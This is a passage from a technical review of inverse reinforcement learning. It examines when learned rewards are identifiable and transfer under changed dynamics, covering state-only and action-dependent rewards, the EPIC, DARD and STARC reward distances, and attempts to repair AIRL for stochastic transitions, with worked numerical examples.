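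Rarely visited states cause the same trouble in practice. An endless recording of a soft-optimal demonstrator would cover every state it can reach, but a finite one can miss some. The demonstrator chooses an action whose value is 9 below the best with a probability of about 0.0001, so there is an 88% chance that the action never occurs in a recording of 1,000 choices. If the missing action is the only way into part of the environment, the learned rewards there are guesses.

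### Demonstrations that show only the best action

The theorems about state-only rewards compare whole soft-optimal policies, including how often the demonstrator takes its second-best action. A strictly optimal demonstrator shows only which action is best. Cao and colleagues trace this limit to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on optimal control.

An agent is on a ring of eight cells, one of which is the goal. It can move either way or stay, and its true reward is 1 for each step at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Transitions are deterministic and all cells are linked, so a soft-optimal policy would determine the reward up to a constant. A strictly optimal agent takes the shorter route to the goal and stays there.

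The reward r'(s) = −(distance to the goal) produces the same behaviour, as does any other reward that falls as the distance grows. An agent on the shortest route is always as close to the goal as it could be by then, so no other route gives a higher reward at any step. The distance is a function of the state, but it is computed from the old connections between cells.

If we now cut the link between the goal and one of its neighbours, P, the only route from P to the goal passes through cells at old distances 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. With γ = 0.9, staying at P forever earns −1 per step under r', for a discounted total of −10. Taking the detour earns −(1 + 0.9·2 + 0.81·3 + …), which comes to −11.83. An agent optimising r' therefore stays at P and never reaches the goal. Under the true reward, staying is worth 0 and the detour is worth 4.78.

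The starting cell matters too. The table shows costs under r' after the cut.

| Starting cell | Go to P and wait there | Go the long way round |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 11.83 |
| One step beyond P | 11 | 12.03 |
| Two steps beyond P | 12.9 | 11.14 |

The agent goes the long way and reaches the goal from the third cell and every other cell on that side of the ring, so a test that started there would not reveal the problem. An agent with a discount factor γ above about 0.92 would also pass, because the detour from P would give it a higher return than waiting forever.

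Rules for choosing among the rewards that fit can't fix this. One of the first inverse reinforcement learning methods (Ng and Russell, 2000) picks a state-only reward under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. But on the ring, a demonstrator that wants to be at the goal and one that dislikes distance itself produce identical recordings. Any rule that uses only the recordings infers the same reward for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Fitting a soft-optimal model by maximum likelihood doesn't help either. No finite reward makes the best action certain, so scaling the reward up can always improve the fit, and the learned reward depends on the regularisation or on when training stops.

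The two demonstrators differ in how often they stay put instead of moving towards the goal. Under the true reward, discounting makes moving one cell closer less valuable the further the agent is from the goal. The Q-value of moving towards the goal exceeds that of staying by 0.9 at P and by 0.73 two cells further out. Under r', this margin grows from 0.9 to 2.44 over the same distance. If the demonstrator gives entropy a weight of 0.1, it stays put at P about once in 8,100 choices under either reward. Two cells further out, it stays put about once in 1,500 choices under the true reward and practically never under r'.

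Telling the rewards apart therefore takes thousands of recorded choices per cell from a demonstrator this skilled. It takes far fewer from a clumsier one, as long as mistakes that lose more reward are rarer in the way the model assumes. Mistakes with other causes, such as a sticky joystick, would lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. Researchers can also ask the demonstrator how much worse the alternatives are.

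### True rewards that depend on the action

Kim and colleagues want a model of a decision maker to be flexible enough to produce realistic behaviour and restricted enough for behaviour to reveal the reward. Limiting the reward to states makes it easier to infer from behaviour but makes the model less flexible. For example, if the demonstrator cares about effort, a state-only model can represent this only as a preference for or against particular states.

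Suppose that from a state S, action x has reward −2 and leads to X, while action y has reward 0 and leads to Y. Valued from S, being in X is worth 1 and being in Y is worth 0. The total is −2 + 1 = −1 for x and 0 for y, so the demonstrator prefers y and, if soft-optimal, chooses it with probability 0.731. A state-only reward can match this probability exactly, but only by making X worth 1 less than Y, when X is actually worth 1 more.

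If we then swap the destinations, action x, which has a penalty of 2, leads to Y, and action y, which has no penalty, leads to X. Under the true reward, y is now better than x by 3. The state-only reward is still higher for Y, so an agent that optimises it usually takes the penalty of 2 and reaches the worse destination.

| Reward model | Inferred worth of X minus Y | Probability of y in training | Probability of y after the exchange |
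|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| State-only | −1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| State reward plus an assumed cost of 1 for x | 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| State reward plus the correct cost of 2 for x | 1 | 0.731 | 0.953 |

More data from S would not reveal the mistake, but data from a second starting state could. Suppose we add a state U from which the agent can reach X or Y equally easily. In U the demonstrator prefers X by 1, while its choices in S seem to show that it prefers Y by 1. No state-only reward fits both. For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares compromise, which here makes X and Y equally good. This is also wrong, but the poor fit at least signals that something is missing from the model.

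Effort has this effect in movement tasks because it makes an agent approach its target gradually. For example, a robot on a line moves from s to s + a, with a penalty of s² for its distance from the target at 0 and a² for effort. With γ = 0.9, the best move covers 59% of the remaining distance. A soft-optimal robot's moves vary randomly around the best one, and the log-probability of move a is −C(a + 0.59s)² plus a constant, for some positive C.

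A state-only reward could explain these moves only if the log-probability were a function of s plus a function of the destination s + a. The first term does not depend on a, and changing s has the same effect on the second as changing a. The log-probability's second derivative with respect to a would therefore equal its mixed derivative with respect to a and s. Here the two are −2C and −2C·0.59, so no smooth state-only reward can reproduce the behaviour. This extends Cao and colleagues' result for quadratic rewards to other smooth rewards.

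How much this matters for the standard robot benchmarks is uncertain. Their true rewards penalise torque, and AIRL's score on HalfCheetah halved when its reward could no longer depend on the action. But other methods imitated well on HalfCheetah with state-only rewards, perhaps because the torque penalties in that task are small. Errors would probably be larger when the best route depends on the effort required, for example when a loaded robot can choose between stairs and a ramp.

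### Modelling the cost separately or enlarging the state

Designers often know the effort penalty, so they can address the problem of effort by writing the reward as g(s) − c(s,a), computing the penalty c from the motor commands, and learning only g. In the example, the demonstrator's preference of 1 for y then equals the penalty of 2 minus the advantage of X, so the learned advantage of X is 1, which is correct. The conditions for recovering g are the same as for a purely state-only reward, because c cancels out of the difference between two candidate rewards.

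The assumed cost doesn't have to be exact. If the designer assumes a cost of c for action x, the fitted model favours y by 2c − 1 after the exchange, so a strictly optimal agent chooses correctly for any c above one half. A soft-optimal agent is more sensitive to this value, as the table shows for c = 1.

Econometricians have long worked this way. Kang gives the example of John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines, which specifies the price of a new engine instead of estimating it. If the designer knows what the cost depends on but not how much the demonstrator minds it, the weight on the cost is also unknown. Choices in S alone can't determine that weight, since a high cost and an attractive X would explain them equally well. Adding choices from U, where the cost doesn't apply, determines both the weight and how attractive X is.

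A deadline of the kind Kim and colleagues assume could also isolate the cost. If the episode ends immediately after the choice in S, the demonstrator gets no reward from being in X, so only the cost affects the choice and the probability of picking x is 0.119. If the demonstrator has time to benefit from X, the probability is 0.269. The log-odds rise from −2 to −1, and the difference of 1 is the worth of X.

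The other reply is to record the agent's last action in the state. A state-only reward can then penalize the effort of that action one step later, with a penalty of 2/0.9 = 2.22 to make up for the delay. This removes the misspecification but can create a gap in the data. In training, the agent always arrives in X by action x and in Y by action y. After the exchange, it arrives in X by y and in Y by x, and the demonstrations contain neither combination. The learned reward carries over only if it is the sum of one term for the place and one for the last action, and if the training data are varied enough to separate the two terms.

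Adding too much to the state defeats the purpose of restricting the reward to it. If the state records the previous state and action, any state-action reward can be written as a state-only reward by giving it one step later and dividing it by γ. This includes log π(a|s), which makes an agent imitate the demonstrator under any dynamics.

A physical quantity such as battery charge is a more modest addition to the state. If an action uses one unit of charge and the battery never recharges, a single penalty of 2 for the action is equivalent to a penalty of 0.22 at every later step, since 0.22·(0.9 + 0.81 + …) is about 2. The battery reward and the per-action reward agree in training but differ when a worn motor starts to use twice the charge for the same command. The battery penalty then doubles, while the per-action penalty stays the same. We can't tell from demonstrations with the old motor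 which the demonstrator would want.

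## 2020 to 2026: rewards defined on transitions when the dynamics change

A transition reward can depend on where an action leads, so by the 1999 theorem any potential shaping it contains leaves the optimal policies unchanged under all dynamics. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, add that such rewards can be easier to learn in highly stochastic environments. But demonstrations provide less information about them, because a demonstrator chooses its action before it knows the next state. Its choices depend on the average reward over next states, not on how the reward varies among them.

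### Moving reward between successor states

Suppose action a leads from state s to x or y with probability ½ each. Adding 10 to the reward for arriving in x and subtracting 10 from the reward for arriving in y leaves the expected reward for taking a in s unchanged. If the dynamics change so that a leads to x with probability 0.9 and to y with probability 0.1, the same alteration raises that expected reward by 0.9·10 − 0.1·10 = 8.

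For example, suppose the true reward is 0 for action a and 5 for action b, and later rewards are the same whatever the agent does. A soft-optimal demonstrator picks b 99.3% of the time, and so does an agent using the altered reward. After the dynamics change, the true reward is still higher for b by 5, but the altered reward is higher for a by 3, so the agent picks b only 4.7% of the time.

Potential shaping that added 10 on arrival in x would subtract the same discounted amount on the next step, but the altered reward includes no such subtraction.

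In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) define S'-redistribution as any change to a reward that preserves its average over next states for each state and action. They prove that a soft-optimal policy determines a transition reward up to S'-redistribution and potential shaping. In an environment with 16 states and 4 actions, the size of AIRL's random test environments, a transition reward has 16·4·16 = 1,024 entries, while the policy has 16·3 = 48 independent probabilities. Of the 976 degrees of freedom that remain, shaping accounts for 16 and redistribution for 960.

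Skalse and colleagues prove that this freedom can change average rewards under new dynamics. For any true reward, any two dynamics T and T', and any table of numbers L(s,a), some redistribution of the true reward under T has the average L(s,a) under T' for every state-action pair whose next-state probabilities differ between T and T'. For each such pair, the rewards for the possible next states must satisfy two linear equations, one fixing the average under T and the other under T'. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. Even perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy therefore leaves the average reward of those pairs under T' undetermined. Skalse and colleagues point out that this applies to robots that learn a reward in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from reality.

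The theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards, however. If the probability of reaching x rises only from 0.5 to 0.51, an error of 8 in the average requires rewards of +400 and −400. A redistribution that changes no single reward by more than B shifts the average for a state-action pair by at most B times the sum of |T'(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a)| over next states. With B = 10, the shift in this example is at most 0.2, though the agent may incur that error at every step. A method that keeps its rewards small can therefore tolerate small changes in the dynamics. The demonstrations alone do not ensure this, since they would fit the larger rewards equally well.

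Rewards of the form r(s) or r(s,a) do not take the next state as input, so redistribution cannot alter them. Skalse and colleagues note that shaping can still remain in such rewards, and that with deterministic transitions r(s,a) can contain all of it. Removing s' therefore replaces the ambiguity from redistribution with ambiguity from this absorbed shaping.

### Transitions that never occurred

With deterministic dynamics, each action has a single next state, so there is no reward to divide among next states. Rewards for transitions that cannot happen can still take any value, because those transitions have probability zero and don't affect any average. With 16 states and 4 actions, only 64 of the 1,024 reward entries affect behaviour. In the earlier three-state swap, the transitions to the new destinations had probability zero before the swap, so their rewards could take any value.

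Dropping the action from the reward helps it stay valid when the dynamics change, because r(s,s') gives a move the same value whichever action produces it. Under deterministic dynamics, two rewards of this form with the same soft-optimal policy differ by a potential-shaping term γψ(s') − ψ(s), for some function ψ of the state, on every move that some action can produce. If the true reward also has the form r(s,s'), the learned reward is therefore disentangled with respect to all dynamics that use only those moves, including stochastic ones.

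This result doesn't need the decomposability condition. On the chessboard-coloured grid, a reward on moves can contain the same kind of undetected error as a state-only reward. The error can cause the same problem when the agent gains a "stay" action, since no demonstration contains a move from a cell to itself. The two forms differ when shared predecessors link all states. The demonstrations then determine a state-only reward up to a constant, so it gives every new move the right value, but they still provide no data on r(s,s') for moves that never occurred.

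When transitions are stochastic, some redistributions can also be detected because the reward for a transition is the same whichever action causes it. If another action in s led to x with probability 0.9 and to y with probability 0.1 during training, adding 10 to the reward for reaching x and subtracting 10 from the reward for reaching y would make that action look better by 8, which would be inconsistent with the demonstrator's choices. If every state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states, only shaping remains undetectable. Cao and colleagues used the same condition for state-only rewards.

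Comparisons between pieces of recorded behaviour can also settle how the reward splits. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares short recordings and prefers each with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The log-odds of preferring a single step to an empty recording equal that step's reward, so enough comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Because the person sees each outcome before judging it, the comparisons reveal the difference of 20 between arriving in x and arriving in y. This relies on the assumed pattern of mistakes, since the choices of a person who never made any would reveal only the order of the options. In both cases, the rewards of transitions that cannot occur stay undetermined.

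### EPIC: comparing rewards without using the dynamics

Researchers who know the true reward can measure how far a learned reward is from it. Comparing the two entry by entry doesn't work, because shaping can make equivalent rewards look very different. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, that removes shaping without using the dynamics. It first converts each reward into a standard form,

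C(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γE[ r(s',A,S') ] − E[ r(s,A,S') ] − γE[ r(S,A,S') ],

where S and S' are independent random states and A is a random action. If r contains shaping with potential Φ, the second term contributes −γΦ(s') and the third +Φ(s), which cancel the shaping in the first. The last term cancels what remains of the averages.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning that two different functions can have distance zero. Rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive factor have distance zero.

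For a state-only reward, the standard form reduces to γ times the difference between r(s') and the average of r, which is the reward received on arrival. EPIC can also detect absorbed shaping. In the first example of this kind, with a start state and two destinations, the properly shaped reward has distance 0 from the true one. The table with absorbed shaping has distance 0.59 when all combinations of state, action and next state are weighted equally.

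Gleave and colleagues give another example on a 3 × 3 grid, where two rewards they call Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff is to accept a penalty of 1 and walk along the top row, away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, a difference that a test in the deterministic grid would miss.

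They also prove a bound that covers new dynamics. An agent that optimises reward B instead of reward A loses at most

16K‖A‖D/(1 − γ)

in total reward under A, where D is the EPIC distance and ‖A‖ measures the size of A. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions that the optimal policies for A and B make under the new dynamics. The loss therefore goes to zero as the distance does. The bound is too loose to interpret a distance like 0.27, though. With 16 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 1,024, and D is then multiplied by 163,840‖A‖.

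Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in Fu and colleagues' maze, where the wall moves between training and test. They compared four learned rewards with the true one and trained new policies on each. They also designed a fifth reward, Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one rarely visited state, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives mean scores over nine runs. Random coverage comes from a policy that acts at random, and mixed coverage also includes an expert's transitions.

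| Reward | EPIC distance, random coverage | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | Score in training maze | Score in test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
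| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Wulfe and colleagues report that the two rewards that transferred take s, a and s' as inputs. Both were learned from reward labels and preferences, which show how the reward depends on the next state, rather than from demonstrations. The result agrees with the theory, although moving one wall is a small change in the dynamics.

State-only AIRL did much worse here than in the two earlier maze studies, where it came close to the true reward. It failed even in the training maze. The policy trained alongside the reward scored −5.43 there, so Gleave and colleagues suspect that the learned reward is reasonable only on the transitions this policy takes, while a policy trained from scratch takes others.

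Mirage exposes a similar weakness in EPIC, a distance that can detect errors only on transitions included in its coverage distribution. Random behaviour rarely reaches the altered state, so with random coverage Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward.

### DARD: the objection to impossible transitions

EPIC draws S and S' independently, so it evaluates rewards on transitions that may be physically impossible. Gleave and colleagues intended this because such transitions could become possible under new dynamics. Wulfe and colleagues object that a learned reward is unreliable on such transitions, for example when a home robot teleports across a room. No training data resemble this, so the reward a neural network assigns to it is arbitrary.

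Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), takes next states from a model of the dynamics:

C_T(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γE[ r(s',A,S'') ] − E[ r(s,A,S') ] − γE[ r(S',A,S'') ].

Here S' is the state that follows s after a random action, and S'' is the state that follows s'. The last term still pairs S' with an S'' that may not be able to follow it, because S'' is chosen as a successor of s'. Shaping cancels only if S'' is chosen this way. But both states are close to the original transition, so the pairs are more realistic than EPIC's.

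Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. One of their rewards equals the true reward plus shaping on possible transitions and is random noise on impossible ones. They also trained two networks to predict the shaped reward, one on ordinary transitions and the other on shuffled ones, which pair states with randomly chosen actions and next states. The distances below use coverage from random actions, and the scores come from policies trained on each reward.

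| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: score | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression, ordinary transitions | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Regression, shuffled transitions | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
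| Preference comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC assigns the noise reward a large distance, although policies trained on it do as well as any. In Reacher, it also places the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than the first regression reward, even though the preference reward scores far lower. DARD ranks these two correctly, but their distances (0.050 and 0.064) differ much less than their scores (82.3 and 32.8). Training on shuffled transitions brings EPIC's distance close to zero, which indicates that the network's predictions on impossible transitions caused the problem. This remedy requires someone who can label such transitions.

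Whether EPIC's large distances are mistakes depends on the intended use. The scores come from environments whose dynamics did not change. If new dynamics made some of the impossible transitions possible, the noise reward would mislead an agent there, and DARD's distance of 0 would not reveal this. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that DARD assumes similar dynamics when the reward is used. They also advise against using DARD where neighbouring transitions have almost equal rewards, such as when a robot moves towards a target in tiny steps, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

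Neither EPIC nor DARD ignores redistribution. In the earlier example with states L, M and R, the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) give the same policy in training, but both distances between them are 0.82 when coverage comes from random actions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose distances that treat the two rewards as identical. In a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and a positive factor, and STARC distances ignore all three. One version replaces each reward with the advantage of every action under a chosen policy, which no longer depends on the next state.

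Skalse, Motwani and colleagues report that STARC distances track the worst possible loss of reward more closely than EPIC or DARD, but this holds for the dynamics used to compute them. If action a starts to lead to L and action b to R, the two rewards in the example favour opposite actions, and a distance of zero computed in the old environment is misleading. Someone who knows the new dynamics can recompute the distance under them, but without that knowledge it is impossible to tell from any distance how much reward an error will lose. As Gleave and colleagues point out, the new environment might move the agent to a random state whatever it does, in which case even a completely wrong reward does no harm.

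### Which changes of dynamics affect a known reward

The question changes if the reward is known and only the dynamics vary. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) calls two dynamics equivalent for a class of rewards if they give the same optimal actions in every state for every reward in the class. Transition rewards include all state-action rewards, which include all state-only rewards. Equivalence for all transition rewards therefore implies equivalence for all state-action rewards, which in turn implies equivalence for all state-only rewards. Batra proves that neither implication can be reversed.

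If an action's next-state probabilities change in a state with at least two actions, some transition reward has different optimal actions before and after. One such reward averages 0 over that action's next states under the old dynamics T and 1 under the new dynamics T', and is zero for all other transitions. Every action is equally good under T, but the chosen action is strictly better than the others under T'. The same freedom to choose a separate reward for each next state makes redistribution dangerous. A change can leave the optimal actions the same for every transition reward only if it occurs in a state with a single action, and only if rewarding visits to that state never affects which actions are optimal.

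State-action rewards can also fail to distinguish dynamics that differ more. Suppose that under T every action fails with probability 1/9 and leaves the agent where it is. Under T' actions never fail, but at each step the agent has a 1 in 81 chance of landing in a state drawn at random from all states. With γ = 0.9, T and T' have the same optimal actions for every state-action reward. Failures delay the agent's plans and random jumps cut them short, and at these rates both effectively reduce the discount factor to 8/9. A transition reward can distinguish T from T'. For example, a penalty of 9 whenever one particular action leaves the agent in place averages 1 per attempt under T and almost nothing under T'.

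This pair belongs to a family that Batra describes exactly. Two dynamics are equivalent for state-action rewards if and only if

T'(·|s,a) = ( T(·|s,a) + (1/γ) e_s (L − I) ) L⁻¹

for a single invertible matrix L whose rows sum to 1. Here T(·|s,a) is a row of probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and e_s is the row with 1 for state s and 0 elsewhere. With 16 states and 4 actions, dynamics have 960 free parameters. If all transition probabilities are positive, 240 independent directions of change leave the optimal actions the same for every state-action reward.

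For state-only rewards, Batra gives an example with states 0 and 1 and actions a and b. The table shows the probability that each action leads to state 1.

| | T: action a | T: action b | T': action a | T': action b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From state 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| From state 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Under both dynamics, b is always more likely than a to lead to state 1, so b is optimal whenever state 1 has the higher reward. With a reward of 1 in state 1, 0 in state 0 and a γ of 0.9, b is better than a in state 0 by 0.33 under T but by only 0.09 under T'. Adding a bonus of 0.2 for taking a in state 0 makes the reward a state-action reward, and the optimal action in state 0 is then b under T but a under T'.

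Batra's equivalence for state-only rewards concerns only the best action, so soft-optimal policies can still change with the dynamics. With the original reward and no bonus, a soft-optimal agent in state 0 picks b 59% of the time under T and 52% under T'. Equivalence for state-action rewards is stronger because the same matrix L also preserves soft-optimal policies.

State-only rewards are therefore the least sensitive of the three classes to changes in the dynamics, and transition rewards the most. This doesn't show that learning state-only rewards is better, because Batra holds the reward fixed and doesn't address whether a learned reward agrees with the true one. The equivalences do guarantee transfer in one case, when T and T' are equivalent for a class that contains both the true and the learned reward, and these two rewards have the same optimal actions under T. They then also have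 the same optimal actions under T'. But the optimal actions are the same under T and T' in that case, so a copy of an optimal demonstrator's policy would work just as well.

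## 2024 to 2026: attempts to repair AIRL for stochastic transitions

Under stochastic dynamics, AIRL's function f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) generally cannot equal the demonstrator's advantage, log π_E(a|s), because f depends on the next state and the advantage does not. In 2024 one group of researchers responded by changing f. Another changed the algorithm that trains the policy and proposed a new condition on the environment.

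### What AIRL learns when f cannot fit

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, and the episode then ends in state x or state y. Action a leads to x with probability 0.8, and action b with probability 0.2. The demonstrator picks action a 90% of the time, which is soft-optimal if arriving in x is worth 3.66 more than arriving in y (0.6·3.66 ≈ log 9). AIRL's discriminator can score x and y separately, but not a and b.

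If the policy already matches the demonstrator, the discriminator should output 1/2 on every transition, but it can't. Its best fit is exp f = 0.86 for x and 0.49 for y. The policy's average reward, f − log π, is then −0.16 for a and 1.70 for b, so the next update moves the policy away from the demonstrator. Training converges only when the policy picks a about 64% of the time, where f is only 0.99 higher for x than for y. These figures assume exact probabilities, so more demonstrations wouldn't change them.

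The 2026 survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls AIRL's split into reward and shaping "approximate" under stochastic dynamics. In this example, the approximation loses almost three quarters of the true difference in reward.

In some stochastic environments, f can match the advantage exactly and the learned reward may still be wrong. In the earlier example with states L, M and R, action a leads to L or R with equal probability and b leads to M, so the action can always be inferred from the next state. AIRL can therefore match the advantage, but only if h(L) = h(R). Then g must be (½, 0, ½) up to a constant, although the demonstrator's reward could be any (c, 0, 1 − c). The discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and the policy imitates the demonstrator perfectly, but g is correct only if the demonstrator values L and R equally.

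### Averaging over the next state with a learned model

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, replace the potential of the sampled next state by its average under a learned model T̂ of the dynamics:

f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s'|s,a)φ(s') − φ(s), with the sum over next states s'.

R and φ replace g and h. This f does not depend on the outcome of an action, so it can equal the advantage. In the example with one choice, f can differ between a and b by the required log 9, and a policy that picks a with probability 0.9 is then stable.

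The algorithm first runs the current policy and stores the transitions. It fits T̂ to them by maximum likelihood, using an ensemble of seven neural networks that each predict a Gaussian distribution over next states. It uses T̂ to generate synthetic trajectories of four steps. The discriminator then learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's real transitions, and soft actor-critic improves the policy on a mixture of real and synthetic data. The share of synthetic data grows as T̂ becomes more accurate.

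Zhan and colleagues prove that a reward R and its shaped version have the same soft-optimal policy "under all transition dynamics". The proof uses the same transition function T in the shaping term and in the agent's planning, so the shaping term has to be recomputed whenever the dynamics change.

They also bound the effect of errors in T̂. For any reward that explains the demonstrator under the true dynamics, some reward explains it under T̂ and differs from the first by at most

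γnεR_max/(1 − γ),

where n is the number of states, ε bounds the total variation distance between T and T̂, and R_max is the largest possible reward. With 16 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 1.44R_max, which is larger than any reward. The factor n is unnecessary, because total variation already accounts for all next states. Replacing n by 2 gives a valid bound of 0.18R_max. A more serious problem is that they assume a small average error over visited states but state the bound for every state and action, including those the data hardly cover.

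Even with a perfect model, this bound would not guarantee recovery of the reward. It ensures that two sets of possible rewards are close together, but each set contains many rewards, and the bound doesn't determine which one training will find.

### Imitation results in noisy environments

Zhan and colleagues tested imitation on simulated robots, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the interaction steps. The table shows the best mean returns for three of their five tasks. DAC (discriminator actor-critic) is related to GAIL, but it reuses old data and has no shaping term.

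| Noisy task | Demonstrations | Demonstrator | AIRL | DAC | Expected shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 | 1786.0 | 2092.2 | 1000.4 | 2408.4 |
| Hopper | 1000 | 1516.0 | 2744.3 | 2007.1 | 2858.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 1567.4 | 463.9 | 9.5 | 888.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 1000 | 1113.5 | 708.7 | 1046.4 | 1162.8 |
| Walker2d | 10 | 3109.4 | 1170.5 | 101.4 | 2509.0 |
| Walker2d | 1000 | 3268.9 | 3051.3 | 3531.3 | 3497.8 |

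The new method's lead is mostly larger when there are few demonstrations, and it needed 1 million environment steps, while AIRL had 10 million. It also outscored an image-based version of AIRL on two Atari games, by 323 to 148 on Space Invaders and 14,400 to 1,200 on BattleZone. On HalfCheetah without noise it scored 6509.8, compared with 10,102.2 for DAC and 13,498.6 for the demonstrator. Zhan and colleagues suspect that errors in the learned model caused this shortfall. In a separate test on noisy HalfCheetah, returns rose as they enlarged the model's networks, mostly at the smallest sizes.

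It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from averaging φ, because the new method also differs from AIRL in its reinforcement learning algorithm, its reuse of old data and its synthetic trajectories. The synthetic trajectories explain little of the lead over DAC on noisy Hopper, since removing them lowered the score only from 2798.8 to 2694.5, still well above DAC's 2007.1. But Zhan and colleagues did not run the same algorithm with φ evaluated at the sampled next state, which would have isolated the effect of their change to f.

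### Expected shaping and transfer

All of these tests measure imitation in the environment where the demonstrator acted. Zhan and colleagues didn't optimise a learned reward under changed dynamics, although they describe their rewards as "stochastic-invariant".

If an agent kept the old averages after the dynamics changed, f would still equal log π_E, the pure imitation reward. If it recomputed them, a theorem by Zhan and colleagues implies that it would get the same policy as from R alone. Whether the reward stays valid therefore depends on R, which training does not determine because R can depend on the action. Under both stochastic and deterministic dynamics, an exact fit allows the same mixtures of imitation and true reward that AIRL's original form allowed under deterministic dynamics.

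Restricting the reward to states removes the imitation part, but a gap remains. Kang concludes that expected shaping repairs the fit, but that identifying the reward still requires the rank condition of Cao and colleagues. The example with states L, M and R shows the effect of each change, assuming an exact fit. The last column gives the probability of choosing a after the dynamics change so that a leads to L and b leads to R. This probability is 0.289 under the true reward (0, 0, 1).

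| Form of f | Rewards that fit, up to a constant | Probability of a after the change |
|---|---|---|
| State-only g, sampled h(s') | (½, 0, ½) | 0.500 |
| State-only g, averaged h | (c, 0, 1 − c) for any c | anything between 0 and 1 |
| R(s,a), averaged φ | all of the above, log π_E(a\|s) and others | anything between 0 and 1 |

Averaging enlarges the set of candidate rewards here, although the set now includes the true reward. Averaging becomes worthwhile when we add the third action from the earlier example, which always leads to L. AIRL's original f can no longer fit, because two actions with different probabilities can both lead to L. A state-only g with an averaged h does fit, and g must equal the true reward up to a constant because the action-difference matrix now has rank n − 1. So expected shaping can complete the repair if R is state-only and the environment meets the rank condition,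 but Zhan and colleagues do not require either condition.

For action-dependent rewards, one could instead fix the reward of a reference action in each state, as econometricians do. This approach needs choice probabilities, and Kang points out that AIRL supplies them only when transitions are deterministic. Expected shaping would supply them in stochastic environments too, but one could also estimate them directly from the recorded actions.

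### Does soft actor-critic spoil the reward?

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes AIRL's poor transfer in later studies to the algorithm that trains the policy. Several groups had replaced AIRL's original algorithm with soft actor-critic, which needs fewer interactions because it reuses old data. The paper finds that the switch improves imitation on four simulated robots but argues that it leaves the learned reward partly dependent on the policy.

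The argument assumes a demonstrator that maximises a state-only reward r without an entropy bonus, and a learner that includes one with weight α. If the two Q-functions differ only by a function ψ of the state, the learned reward is

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[ψ(s')] − ψ(s) + γαE[log π(a'|s')].

The last term is −γα times the policy's expected entropy in the next state. It appears because the learner's Bellman equation contains entropy, unlike the demonstrator's. The paper concludes that r' cannot be disentangled because the policy depends on the training dynamics.

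However, the assumptions are almost impossible to satisfy together. A policy that is optimal without entropy never takes an inferior action, but a soft-optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability, so a policy can be both only if all actions are equally good in every state. It then chooses uniformly among the k actions, and the extra term is the constant −γα log k, which doesn't affect transfer.

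If the demonstrator is also soft-optimal, as in the 2017 proof, both Bellman equations contain the entropy term and it cancels. If the entropy weights differed, the learner could still recover the true reward multiplied by a constant, because a policy that is soft-optimal for a reward r with weight 1 is also soft-optimal for αr with weight α.

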